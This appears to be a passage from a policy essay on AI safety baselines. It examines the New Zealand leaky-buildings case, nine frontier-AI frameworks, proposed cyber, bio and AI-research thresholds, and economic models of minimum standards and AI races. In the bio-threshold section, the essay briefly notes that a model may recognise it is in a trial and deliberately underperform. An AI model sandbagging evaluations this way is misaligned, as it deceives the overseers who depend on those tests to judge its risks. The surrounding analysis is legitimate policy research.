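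Any of these duties can be precise or vague. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers decide beforehand ("drive no faster than 100 km/h"), while with a standard, in this sense of the word, a court or regulator decides afterwards ("drive no faster than is reasonable"). Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because people have to guess what they mean and somebody has to decide each case. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

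This reasoning favours standards for frontier models, because the models are few and differ from one another. But a judgment after the fact is little use if the harm is a pandemic, so a duty to take "reasonable" precautions against biological misuse would need somebody to judge the precautions before release.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect in January 1993. The building industry had complained about heavy-handed regulation since the late 1970s, and the government hoped that more freedom would make builders more innovative and efficient. Builders could use "alternative solutions" if tests, expert advice and comparisons with approved documents showed that these met the code's requirements, as the economist Brent Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry*. Private certifiers could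 compete with local councils to approve buildings. The law didn't specify any inspections during construction, according to May.

From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand, especially in cities, where they fitted more floor space onto expensive land. They had balconies but no eaves. A continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene covered a timber frame, often with no gap behind it for water to drain. From 1995, builders often left the timber untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks and joints. Water got behind the skin, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames.

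The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its middle estimate was 42,000 homes, for which it put the cost of repairs and related expenses at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

Layton argues that this figure overstates what the change in the law cost the country. House-building prices doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the same repairs come to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Most of the spending also came years after the law passed, and repairs that would have been needed under the old rules shouldn't count. After such adjustments, he estimates a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion. According to Zuccollo and Hensen's *Weathertight buildings* (2012), a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset that cost. The code could therefore have paid for itself, but this doesn't show that it did. The losses also fell heavily on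 particular families.

An official inquiry reported on the leaks in August 2002, in Hunn, Bond and Kernohan's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*. The minister responsible said that no building that complied with the code had yet leaked, and that the difficulty was determining which buildings complied (*Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, Scoop, 2002). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a code requires walls to keep out damaging water, a leaking wall has broken it, but nobody may find out for years.

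May traces the failure mainly to weak checking. The code gave little detail on moisture from outside, and there were no approved methods for keeping it out. Councils and private certifiers couldn't judge how the new walls would perform, and many certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could build where the council was lenient, or pay a private certifier instead, so approval standards fell. Similar walls had failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver suspended their use until new requirements were ready, and American code writers tightened their codes. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have caught them before they became a crisis.

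The danger also built up through separate decisions. Zuccollo and Hensen describe how builders adopted the new style and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, gradually removing the defences that had kept older houses dry. By the time owners sued, many builders had gone out of business. Councils, which shared legal liability, had to pay those builders' shares, and the national government later took on part of the cost.

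New Zealand's Parliament moved back towards prescription in 2004, although the official reviews had supported the performance-based approach. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) argues against simply restoring the old institutions, because they are too conservative to approve much that is new. New Zealand had not built the new institutions it needed to judge an untried technology whose performance nobody could measure accurately.

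A required performance level for AI would need such institutions too. AI companies also sell new designs whose defects may not show at first, and a developer that can choose its own evaluator could choose a lenient one.

### What nine AI frameworks share

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by not setting performance levels. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, covering events up to June 2026. Six are American state laws or bills. Two of these are from California, including one that the governor vetoed, and the others are from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The remaining three frameworks are the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic.

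All nine require or commit developers to do four things:

- write and follow a safety framework
- assess the risks of their models
- take measures to reduce those risks
- publish the framework, though often with parts removed

Publication is a disclosure duty, and the rest are management duties. For biological weapons, these duties require a developer to consider whether its model could help someone make one, take some action to address that risk, and tell the public roughly what it has done. The developer largely decides what level of help is unacceptable.

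The frameworks differ more over what they cover.

| | American state laws and bills | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Only developers in California's current law, New York and Massachusetts; also outside evaluators in Illinois and Michigan | Developers, with light duties for companies that adapt a model |
| Which models | In California, New York and Massachusetts, those above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from companies with revenue of at least $500 million; in Michigan, a test based on spending | Those above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and any others that the European AI Office designates |
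| Which risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control; usually also loss of control over AI | The same, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| How much harm | At least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or $1 billion in damage | One death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, cybersecurity, rights, property or the environment |

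In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about fifteen more between the two compute thresholds, so the lower European threshold covered roughly six times as many models. The definitions of harm differ partly because they serve different purposes. The American figures define a catastrophe that developers must try to prevent, while the European list defines an incident that they must report.

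The duties shared by the nine frameworks, which CSIS calls an emerging global baseline, are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The same few companies commented on all nine, some of the same experts worked on frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic, and state legislators copied from one another. The state bills also lost their most disputed parts over time. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no newer bill in the comparison includes this requirement. Legislators in California and New York added mandatory outside evaluation and then removed it, though Illinois kept it. New York also dropped a clause forbidding developers to release a model that posed too great a risk, which was the closest any of these states came to setting a performance level.

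### Deriving common thresholds

Each company still sets its own capability thresholds, and these are hard to compare. For cyber security, Google DeepMind based its threshold on how much extra harm a model would cause, OpenAI based its threshold on what the model could do, and Anthropic had no formal threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them.

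For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack *j*, they multiply the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success:

E[H<sub>j</sub>] = N<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub> × h<sub>j</sub>

They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, the factor is between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on how skilled the attacker is.

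In the cyber calculation, worldwide harm without AI is $500 billion a year, divided among ten types of attack. Large companies, for example, face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year. Half succeed, causing $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. A model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. Across all ten types, public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

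California's law counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. To stay below that figure, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the public level.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weak. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion. The exposure factors are their own guesses. They leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They also compare a yearly world total with a legal limit for a single incident. A different method gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%.

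They still hold that public access exceeds the $1 billion limit across the whole range of estimates. But they also calculate that a model that never completes a full test attack would add $49.9 billion, so the limit barely distinguishes Mythos Preview from its weaker predecessors.

This may be why the proposed minimum doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a number of trials set in advance. No model released up to February 2026 completed the attack. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended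 targets.

The test is much easier to audit than an estimate of worldwide harm, but it has a statistical flaw. Which models cross the threshold would depend largely on the number of trials. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the trigger requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses, a single success is enough. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would therefore cross the threshold 18% of the time in ten trials and 87% of the time in a hundred.

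The two April models illustrate the case for a common minimum. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's own threshold, and the company added safeguards and restricted some access. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no formal procedure, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still limited the model to vetted organizations, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to.

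For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. An attacker with a 1% chance of completing one laboratory stage can't have an overall chance above 1%, however good the model's advice on planning. Alternative routes through a stage raise the chance of completing it, so two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance together. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation may also make the difficult stages easier.

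They can't turn this into a usable minimum. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to check an estimate against. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, and about 52% on a practical virology test where experts score about 22%, but neither result shows whether someone could complete an attack. Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closer. In these trials, one model multiplied scores by 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no margins of error. A model may also detect that it is in a trial and perform below its ability. So nobody can yet defend the performance level of 1.2 times in the first table.

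The third threshold is for automated AI research, where AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no particular attack to model, so Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress. OpenAI's threshold is roughly five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months", while Anthropic's is double the normal rate, which they measure over a year. If the normal rate is r₀ per year, the extra progress is (2r₀ − r₀) × 1 = r₀ under Anthropic's threshold and (5r₀ − r₀) × m/12 = r₀m/3 over *m* months under OpenAI's. These are equal when *m* is 3, so the common minimum is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This also fits Google DeepMind's looser wording about "substantially accelerating" progress.

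An index that combines many AI tests measures progress. Mythos Preview scored 161, and an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, based on two older Anthropic models, is 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.66 times the normal one, well short of five times.

This threshold is the most practical of the three, but it has gaps too. It can't show that AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computers. It detects acceleration only after it has happened, and the result may change as new tests enter the index. The companies' thresholds match only if "several months" is read as three. A common minimum built from existing thresholds also tends towards the most permissive one. Progress at 2.66 times the normal rate is faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though over a shorter period.

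### The charge of half measures

Critics object that duties to follow a process or publish a document leave companies free to do harm. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that American AI policy consists largely of such duties. Transparency doesn't give anyone the power to change a system, and a company can bury a damaging fact under many harmless ones. Audits and assessments can become box-checking. They think the greater danger is that weak rules lead lawmakers and the public to believe the problem has been dealt with.

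They would keep transparency as a first step but add duties of care and loyalty towards users, rules on design, a right for victims to sue, and bans on the most dangerous systems. They are concerned more with consumers and civil rights than with pathogens, but their criticism also applies to safety frameworks, which can be inadequate and still satisfy the law. Anterola and colleagues note that California's law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a common threshold. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, warns that management duties can also lead to subtle forms of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

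The main reply is that lawmakers can't enforce a performance level that nobody knows how to measure. An arbitrary limit on biological risk might block harmless models and allow dangerous ones, and companies would soon learn to pass the test. Lawmakers can impose management and disclosure duties now, and these produce some of the evidence needed to design a better test. Incident reports, for example, could replace several of the guesses in the cyber calculation.

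This is a good argument for starting with process requirements, but a weaker one for requiring nothing more. If nobody can measure a danger, nobody can tell whether a company's process is reducing it. Companies have little reason to develop a test that might block their own products, so a law may have to require the research. The argument also applies less to some cyber abilities, because a usable test for them already exists.

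The 1997 meat safety rules required companies to run their own safety processes and set an enforceable limit on *Salmonella*, for which there was solid research. There was no such research for *E. coli*, so plants had to test for it against criteria that inspectors couldn't enforce. An AI baseline could likewise require a process for every severe risk and add a performance level wherever a sound test exists.

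Even with better tests, somebody would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Fire engineers have computer models of how fires spread, yet May reports that in a survey of officials who help write building codes, only 20% were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths.

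## How high to set the baseline

Every baseline implies some acceptable level of danger, even if it is never stated as a number. A law that requires two weeks of testing allows dangers that take three weeks to find. Lawmakers can set a baseline that is too weak, which permits harm that a stricter one would have prevented at a reasonable cost, or too rigid, which delays useful products or ties companies to a method after better ones have appeared. A rule that prescribes a particular filter can be both too weak and too rigid if users learn to get past it.

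These errors harm different people. The public bears most of the harm from a weak baseline, as New Zealand's homeowners and councils did after many of the builders had closed. Careful developers also lose, because rivals can skip precautions and undercut them. Under a rigid baseline, customers wait longer or pay more, and small companies may be unable to comply at all. Companies usually know what a rigid rule costs them and can lobby against it, while the future victims of a weak rule don't yet know they will be harmed. Lawmakers therefore probably hear more complaints about rigid rules than about weak ones, at least until there is an accident.

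People who disagree about the risks will also disagree about how high to set the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of testing would delay benefits worth $2 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 billion ÷ 10 trillion, or 1 in 5,000. Someone who thinks the extra month lowers it by 1 in 100 will want the month, but someone who thinks it lowers it by 1 in a million will not, and no existing measurement can settle who is right. A requirement that cost $2 million would only need to lower the probability by 1 in 5 million, so both might accept it. Agreement is easiest on cheap requirements, so it is important to know what a low baseline does.

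### Minimum quality standards

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. Suppose customers would pay $15 more for a well-tested AI model, and testing adds $10 to its cost. If customers can't tell tested models from untested ones, they will pay the same for both. A developer that tests then earns $10 less on each sale and eventually stops testing. Leland showed that this decline in quality is a general problem in such markets. A minimum standard can raise welfare in some cases, though it generally isn't the best possible remedy.

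In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed about the decline but found that a minimum may or may not be desirable. Under one assumption about suppliers' costs, he even rejected the conclusion that these markets generally supply too little quality. Supporters of an AI baseline therefore have to show that a particular minimum would do more good than harm, not just that customers can't judge safety.

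A minimum standard can also improve products that already meet it. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that pay up front for quality and then compete on price. Such firms prefer to sell different qualities, because similar products force them to cut prices. When a minimum makes the low-quality seller improve, the products become more alike and price competition intensifies. The high-quality seller then improves its own product to widen the difference again. For example, a carmaker whose cars stop in 45 metres might reduce that to 40 once its cheaper rivals had to stop within 70.

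The leader can't fully restore the gap, so prices fall relative to quality and more people buy. Ronnen concludes that an appropriate standard improves welfare, and that the case is stronger for safety products, which also protect people other than the buyer. According to *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2011), such a standard also corrects firms' tendency to design for the customer who is barely willing to buy, who cares less about quality than the average customer.

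Ronnen's result depends heavily on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) assumed that firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and found that even a mild minimum reduces total welfare. Pezzino extended this case to three firms and found that a minimum raised average quality, whereas earlier work had found that it lowered average quality when more than two firms competed on price. The minimum still reduced welfare if all the firms were domestic, although foreign entrants might reverse this.

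The frontier AI market has features of both price and quantity competition. Companies publish prices, but the chips they have already bought limit how much they can sell. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a pathogen that would mostly kill other people. The theory therefore gives lawmakers no firm reason to expect that careful AI developers will make their systems even safer when a baseline forces others to improve.

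A minimum shuts out entrants when compliance has a large fixed cost. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California's law, would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $20 million would spend half. The stronger price competition in Ronnen's account makes this worse for a small company because it leaves less margin to recover the cost.

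### How a weak floor can lower safety

These theories assume that one company makes each product, but AI products often pass through two. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into a tool for doctors. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, represent this as a game. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels, and the companies agree how to share revenue. The developer then raises safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. If either company opts out, both earn nothing.

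In the simplest version, the developer's profit U<sub>G</sub> and the specialist's profit U<sub>D</sub> are:

- U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ are cost coefficients. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

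We calculated the following example ourselves from the paper's model, using a revenue share of one half, r = 2 and both cost coefficients equal to 1. The formulas become U<sub>G</sub> = β₁ − β₀² and U<sub>D</sub> = β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Without rules, a specialist that adds x units of safety earns x more and pays x². Its best choice is x = 0.5, whatever safety level β₀ the developer provides. The developer expects this, so it maximizes its own profit, β₀ + 0.5 − β₀², by choosing β₀ = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

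Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.8, which is below the current final safety of 1.0. The developer can now invest nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. The specialist earns only 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than quitting. The developer earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, so it prefers this outcome, and final safety falls to 0.8.

A floor of 0.5 on the developer prevents this. The specialist again adds 0.5 of its own, and final safety returns to 1.0.

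The regulator could instead set a floor of 1.2 for the specialist only. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would lose 1.44 − 1.2 = 0.24 and quit. The developer therefore invests 1.2 − √1.2, or about 0.10, which is just enough to keep the specialist in business. Final safety is 1.2, but the specialist makes no profit.

Nobody builds, also, if the floor θ is above 4. Each company earns θ before costs, so neither can add more than √θ without losing money. Together they can add at most 2√θ, which is less than θ when θ is above 4.

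| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| None | Above 4 | Nobody builds | None | 0 | 0 |

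With these numbers, specialist-only floors below 0.75 change nothing, and those between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one floor below the unregulated level backfires whenever each company gets some of the revenue. In their simulations, the range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger.

The two floors, 0.6 and 1.2, make the product safer and increase both companies' earnings. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this. Once the developer had invested 0.6, the specialist would add 0.5 instead of the promised 0.6, because it would then earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. That would leave the developer with 0.74, less than it earns with no agreement. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

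In almost 50,000 additional numerical cases, where the companies choose performance as well as safety, some floors were harmful and others were beneficial. But the model leaves out rival developers and harm to outsiders. It assumes that companies obey the floors and that everyone can measure safety as a single number. It also assumes that the specialist can't make the product less safe than it was on arrival, though in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

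The risky design for lawmakers is a modest rule that covers only the uses of AI, not the underlying models. Most American frontier AI laws avoid this risk because they place duties on developers.

### A model in which floors don't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training, which has diminishing returns.

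Each firm has a target for total safety training, the point at which further training would cost more than it saves. The provider trains first, and the firm adds only enough to reach the target. A floor therefore has an effect only if it is above the target, in which case the firms have to do more and the provider never does less than before. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simplifying costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining.

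The two models also differ in how specialists respond when a developer does less. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so without a rule, a developer that cuts back gets a less safe final product and less revenue. A floor on the specialist reduces that loss, which gives the developer more reason to cut back. In Tsoy's, firms already fill any gap up to their target, so a low floor gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Lawmakers would need to know how real specialists respond, but neither paper measures this.

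Both models support setting a minimum standard for the developer. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it doesn't capture all the benefits. A very strict standard cuts profits, slows the adoption of AI or drives the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so these results apply more to problems such as bad advice and toxic language than to pathogens.

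### What a minimum does to a race

The supply-chain models each have a single developer, but much of the worry about frontier AI is that developers will race one another. Armstrong and others published an early model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which each firm chooses a level of safety once, and more safety lowers its chance of winning. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut safety, and each cut encourages its rivals to cut theirs.

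A minimum works very well in this model. If every firm had to keep safety at 0.9 or higher, the risk of disaster couldn't exceed 10%, whichever firm won. But the firms choose only once, so the model can't show whether they would respond to the rule by moving faster.

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible rate of AI development. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's progress.

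Whether the firms race depends on λ<sup>eff</sup>, a summary measure of the danger. It is the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual risks. An outcome can last only if neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting outcome has them both keep pace with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last.
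- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and an all-out race can't.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. Speeding up safety research to g = 0.75 lowers them to 0.25 and 0.5, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger.

The paper doesn't include a minimum standard, but it suggests that the effect of one would depend on what it required. A duty to fund safety research could raise g and make restraint easier. A duty to install safeguards could make each level of capability less dangerous, which would give firms less reason to slow down. The total risk might still fall, but by less than if the firms hadn't sped up.

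Disclosure also matters, because a firm can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. In the middle range of danger, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. We calculated the longest tolerable delay from their formulas, using the numbers above with g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate whenever AI is ahead of safety. It is 0.61 time units at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. The time units are arbitrary, but the maximum is about seven times shorter when the disaster rate is a third lower, so firms that see less danger need to watch each other more closely.

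This is a reason to include internal AI systems as well as released ones in a disclosure baseline. But the rule would make restraint possible, not guarantee it, because racing remains a stable outcome no matter how quickly the firms disclose.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies, each dividing its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the starting assumptions, the companies put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe.

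Companies move this fast because each counts only a third of the danger it adds but gets all the benefit of arriving earlier. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of danger, by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N = 3 is the number of companies, r = 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, κ = 7.5% measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π = 0.5 is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With these values, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Companies maximizing their joint profit would accept the delay for a reduction of just r, or 0.25%.

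Gan then requires every company to spend more on safety.

| Computing power that each company must spend on safety | Share it chooses to spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if a common rule also sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The requirement lowers the risk, but the companies offset part of the gain by racing faster. More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed, but only to 66% once they raced faster.

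The common rule in the last column is extreme. At the starting 5% safety share, it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretches the race from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would be 47%, not far below the 53.6% that companies reach with a 25% safety requirement and no limit on pace. Much of the apparent advantage of controlling the pace therefore comes from a slowdown of more than four years.

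The rule also has to cover all three companies. When only one slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from binding all three. But a common rule on pace would meet the same opposition as a compute cap.

Gan finds that companies would also slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This would reveal much more than the disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals learn how capable a system is but not how to build it. Gan acknowledges that the findings would reach foreign rivals. They would also reach people who want to misuse them.

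All of these percentages describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the other values to fit them. The calculation also leaves out any income companies earn from customers during the race, though that income might lead them to spend less on research.

### Whether the minimum becomes the target

Critics of baselines worry that companies will do only what the law requires. The specialist in Laufer's model does this when final safety drops from 1.0 to the legal minimum of 0.8. A company might also find it harder to justify an expensive precaution to its investors if a cheaper one satisfies the law.

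Even if every developer did only the minimum, the public could still gain. Suppose three developers test their models for one, four and eight weeks, and each week of testing halves the chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Their chances of missing it are 50%, 6.25% and 0.4%, which add up to 0.57 expected misses. If a three-week minimum led all of them to test for three weeks, each would have a 12.5% chance, for a total of 0.375. The least careful developer's improvement would outweigh the others' decline. With a two-week minimum, the total would be 0.75, which is worse than having no rule.

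Companies won't necessarily fall that far. They may stay above the minimum because they fear lawsuits or want to attract cautious customers, and Ronnen's leading firm moves further above it. The danger is probably greatest where customers treat compliance as proof of safety, or where a company can pass the work to somebody else. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by setting the minimum close to good current practice. They can also publish test results so customers can see which companies exceed the minimum.

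### Whether a minimum protects large companies

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI see government intervention as a way to protect established companies and their profits. A company that can easily afford a safety team may welcome a law that makes every newcomer hire one. Leland concludes that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, which supports the critics' suspicion.

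The usual way to avoid excessive rigidity is to exempt small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. But a small company can train a dangerous model, so the exemption may leave the baseline too weak. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting small companies from costly audits while still requiring them to report serious incidents.

Leland's prediction also seems to fit AI only partly. Common thresholds built from AI companies' own safety frameworks tend to be permissive, probably because strict rules benefit an industry when they apply to newcomers but burden it when they apply to its existing members. People who suspect industry influence should therefore look at who has to comply.

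In the worked example, when the regulator put a floor of 0.8 on the specialist alone, the developer's profit rose from 0.75 to 0.80 and the specialist's fell to 0.16. With a floor of 1.2, the developer earned 1.19 and the specialist earned nothing. A large developer would therefore have a financial reason to support rules on the uses of AI while opposing rules on the models it trains.

The possible safety benefit of having fewer competitors is a poor guide to how high to set a safety standard, because it would justify almost any rule that kept companies out. In Gan's main calculation, two companies racing face a 53% risk of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%, because each added rival gives the others more reason to hurry. Some people might use these figures to defend a barrier to entry, but Gan doesn't count what customers lose when they have fewer companies to choose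 from.

### Whether procedural duties avoid the tradeoff

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that lawmakers don't have to choose between safety and innovation. Narrow procedural duties, such as documenting how a model performs and keeping test records, should bring large benefits at a small cost. Herbosch compares this to the Pareto principle, under which a small part of the effort produces most of the result. The main examples of such duties are in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules for general-purpose models. Duties on the content of AI systems are more likely to obstruct innovation, because they can rule out whole techniques or require costly human oversight.

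The evidence on costs is thin. Herbosch relies mainly on a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated the compliance costs of the planned AI Act. The argument about benefits comes largely from liability and discrimination law, where victims often lose because the company has all the information. Records help them prove their case. But this only helps if victims can sue and the company can pay, and both might be impossible after a pandemic.

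Fudenberg and Koh's results support Herbosch in one important respect. A requirement to disclose internal capabilities promptly is procedural and might not be very burdensome, yet it could let rivals restrain themselves when they otherwise couldn't. Ordinary record-keeping would affect a race much less, because it doesn't change what a company gains by moving faster.

Procedural duties largely avoid excessive rigidity, but they can easily be too weak. They also vary in how demanding they are. A duty to assess risks might mean a ten-page form or six months of outside testing, and the testing would delay a release just as a performance requirement can. Herbosch does allow some narrow duties on content, tied to existing law.

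### Whether any achievable minimum is enough

Many people who want to ban superintelligence expect any minimum that can pass to be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Gan's figures give this view some support, since they put the risk above 50% even if companies have to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

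The result depends partly on the assumed starting risk. If an unrestrained race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule on pace lowers the risk to 3.8%, so a weak minimum would leave much less risk unaddressed. At 75%, the larger safety requirement would remove 21 percentage points of risk, a large reduction for anyone who takes the estimate seriously.

Supporters of a ban can repeat the objection that a weak law makes a strong one less likely. How much this matters depends on the strong law's chance of passing. Suppose, as a worst case, that passing the 25% safety requirement would permanently rule out a common rule on pace. On Gan's figures, the requirement lowers the risk by 21.4 points for certain, while the common rule would lower it by 69.2 points if it ever passed. Holding out for the common rule is then better only if its chance of passing is above 21.4 ÷ 69.2, or about 31%.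 For a 10% safety requirement, which lowers the risk by only 7.5 points, the threshold drops to about 11%.

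## Voluntary baselines and how far companies have kept them

A voluntary baseline avoids most of the bargaining over a law, because a company that dislikes the baseline can stay out. The leading AI developers have accepted several such baselines since 2023, and each company decides for itself whether to keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

### What can make a promise hold

Suppose a company would save c by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. Outsiders find out with probability q. The company then loses business worth R, and the scandal raises the chance of a new law by p. If that law would cost the company L, and the company cares only about money, it keeps its promise when

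c < q(R + pL)

In an invented example, a test costs a company $20 million, and the chance that anyone discovers it skipped the test is 50%. Discovery would lose the company $10 million in business and make a law that would cost it $400 million 5 percentage points more likely, which adds $20 million to the expected loss. Skipping the test therefore has an expected loss of 0.5 × (10 + 20), or $15 million, so the company skips it. An outside evaluator who raised the chance of discovery to 90% would raise the expected loss to $27 million, and the company would run the test. But if everyone knew that no law was coming, the expected loss would be only $9 million even with the evaluator, and the company would skip the test.

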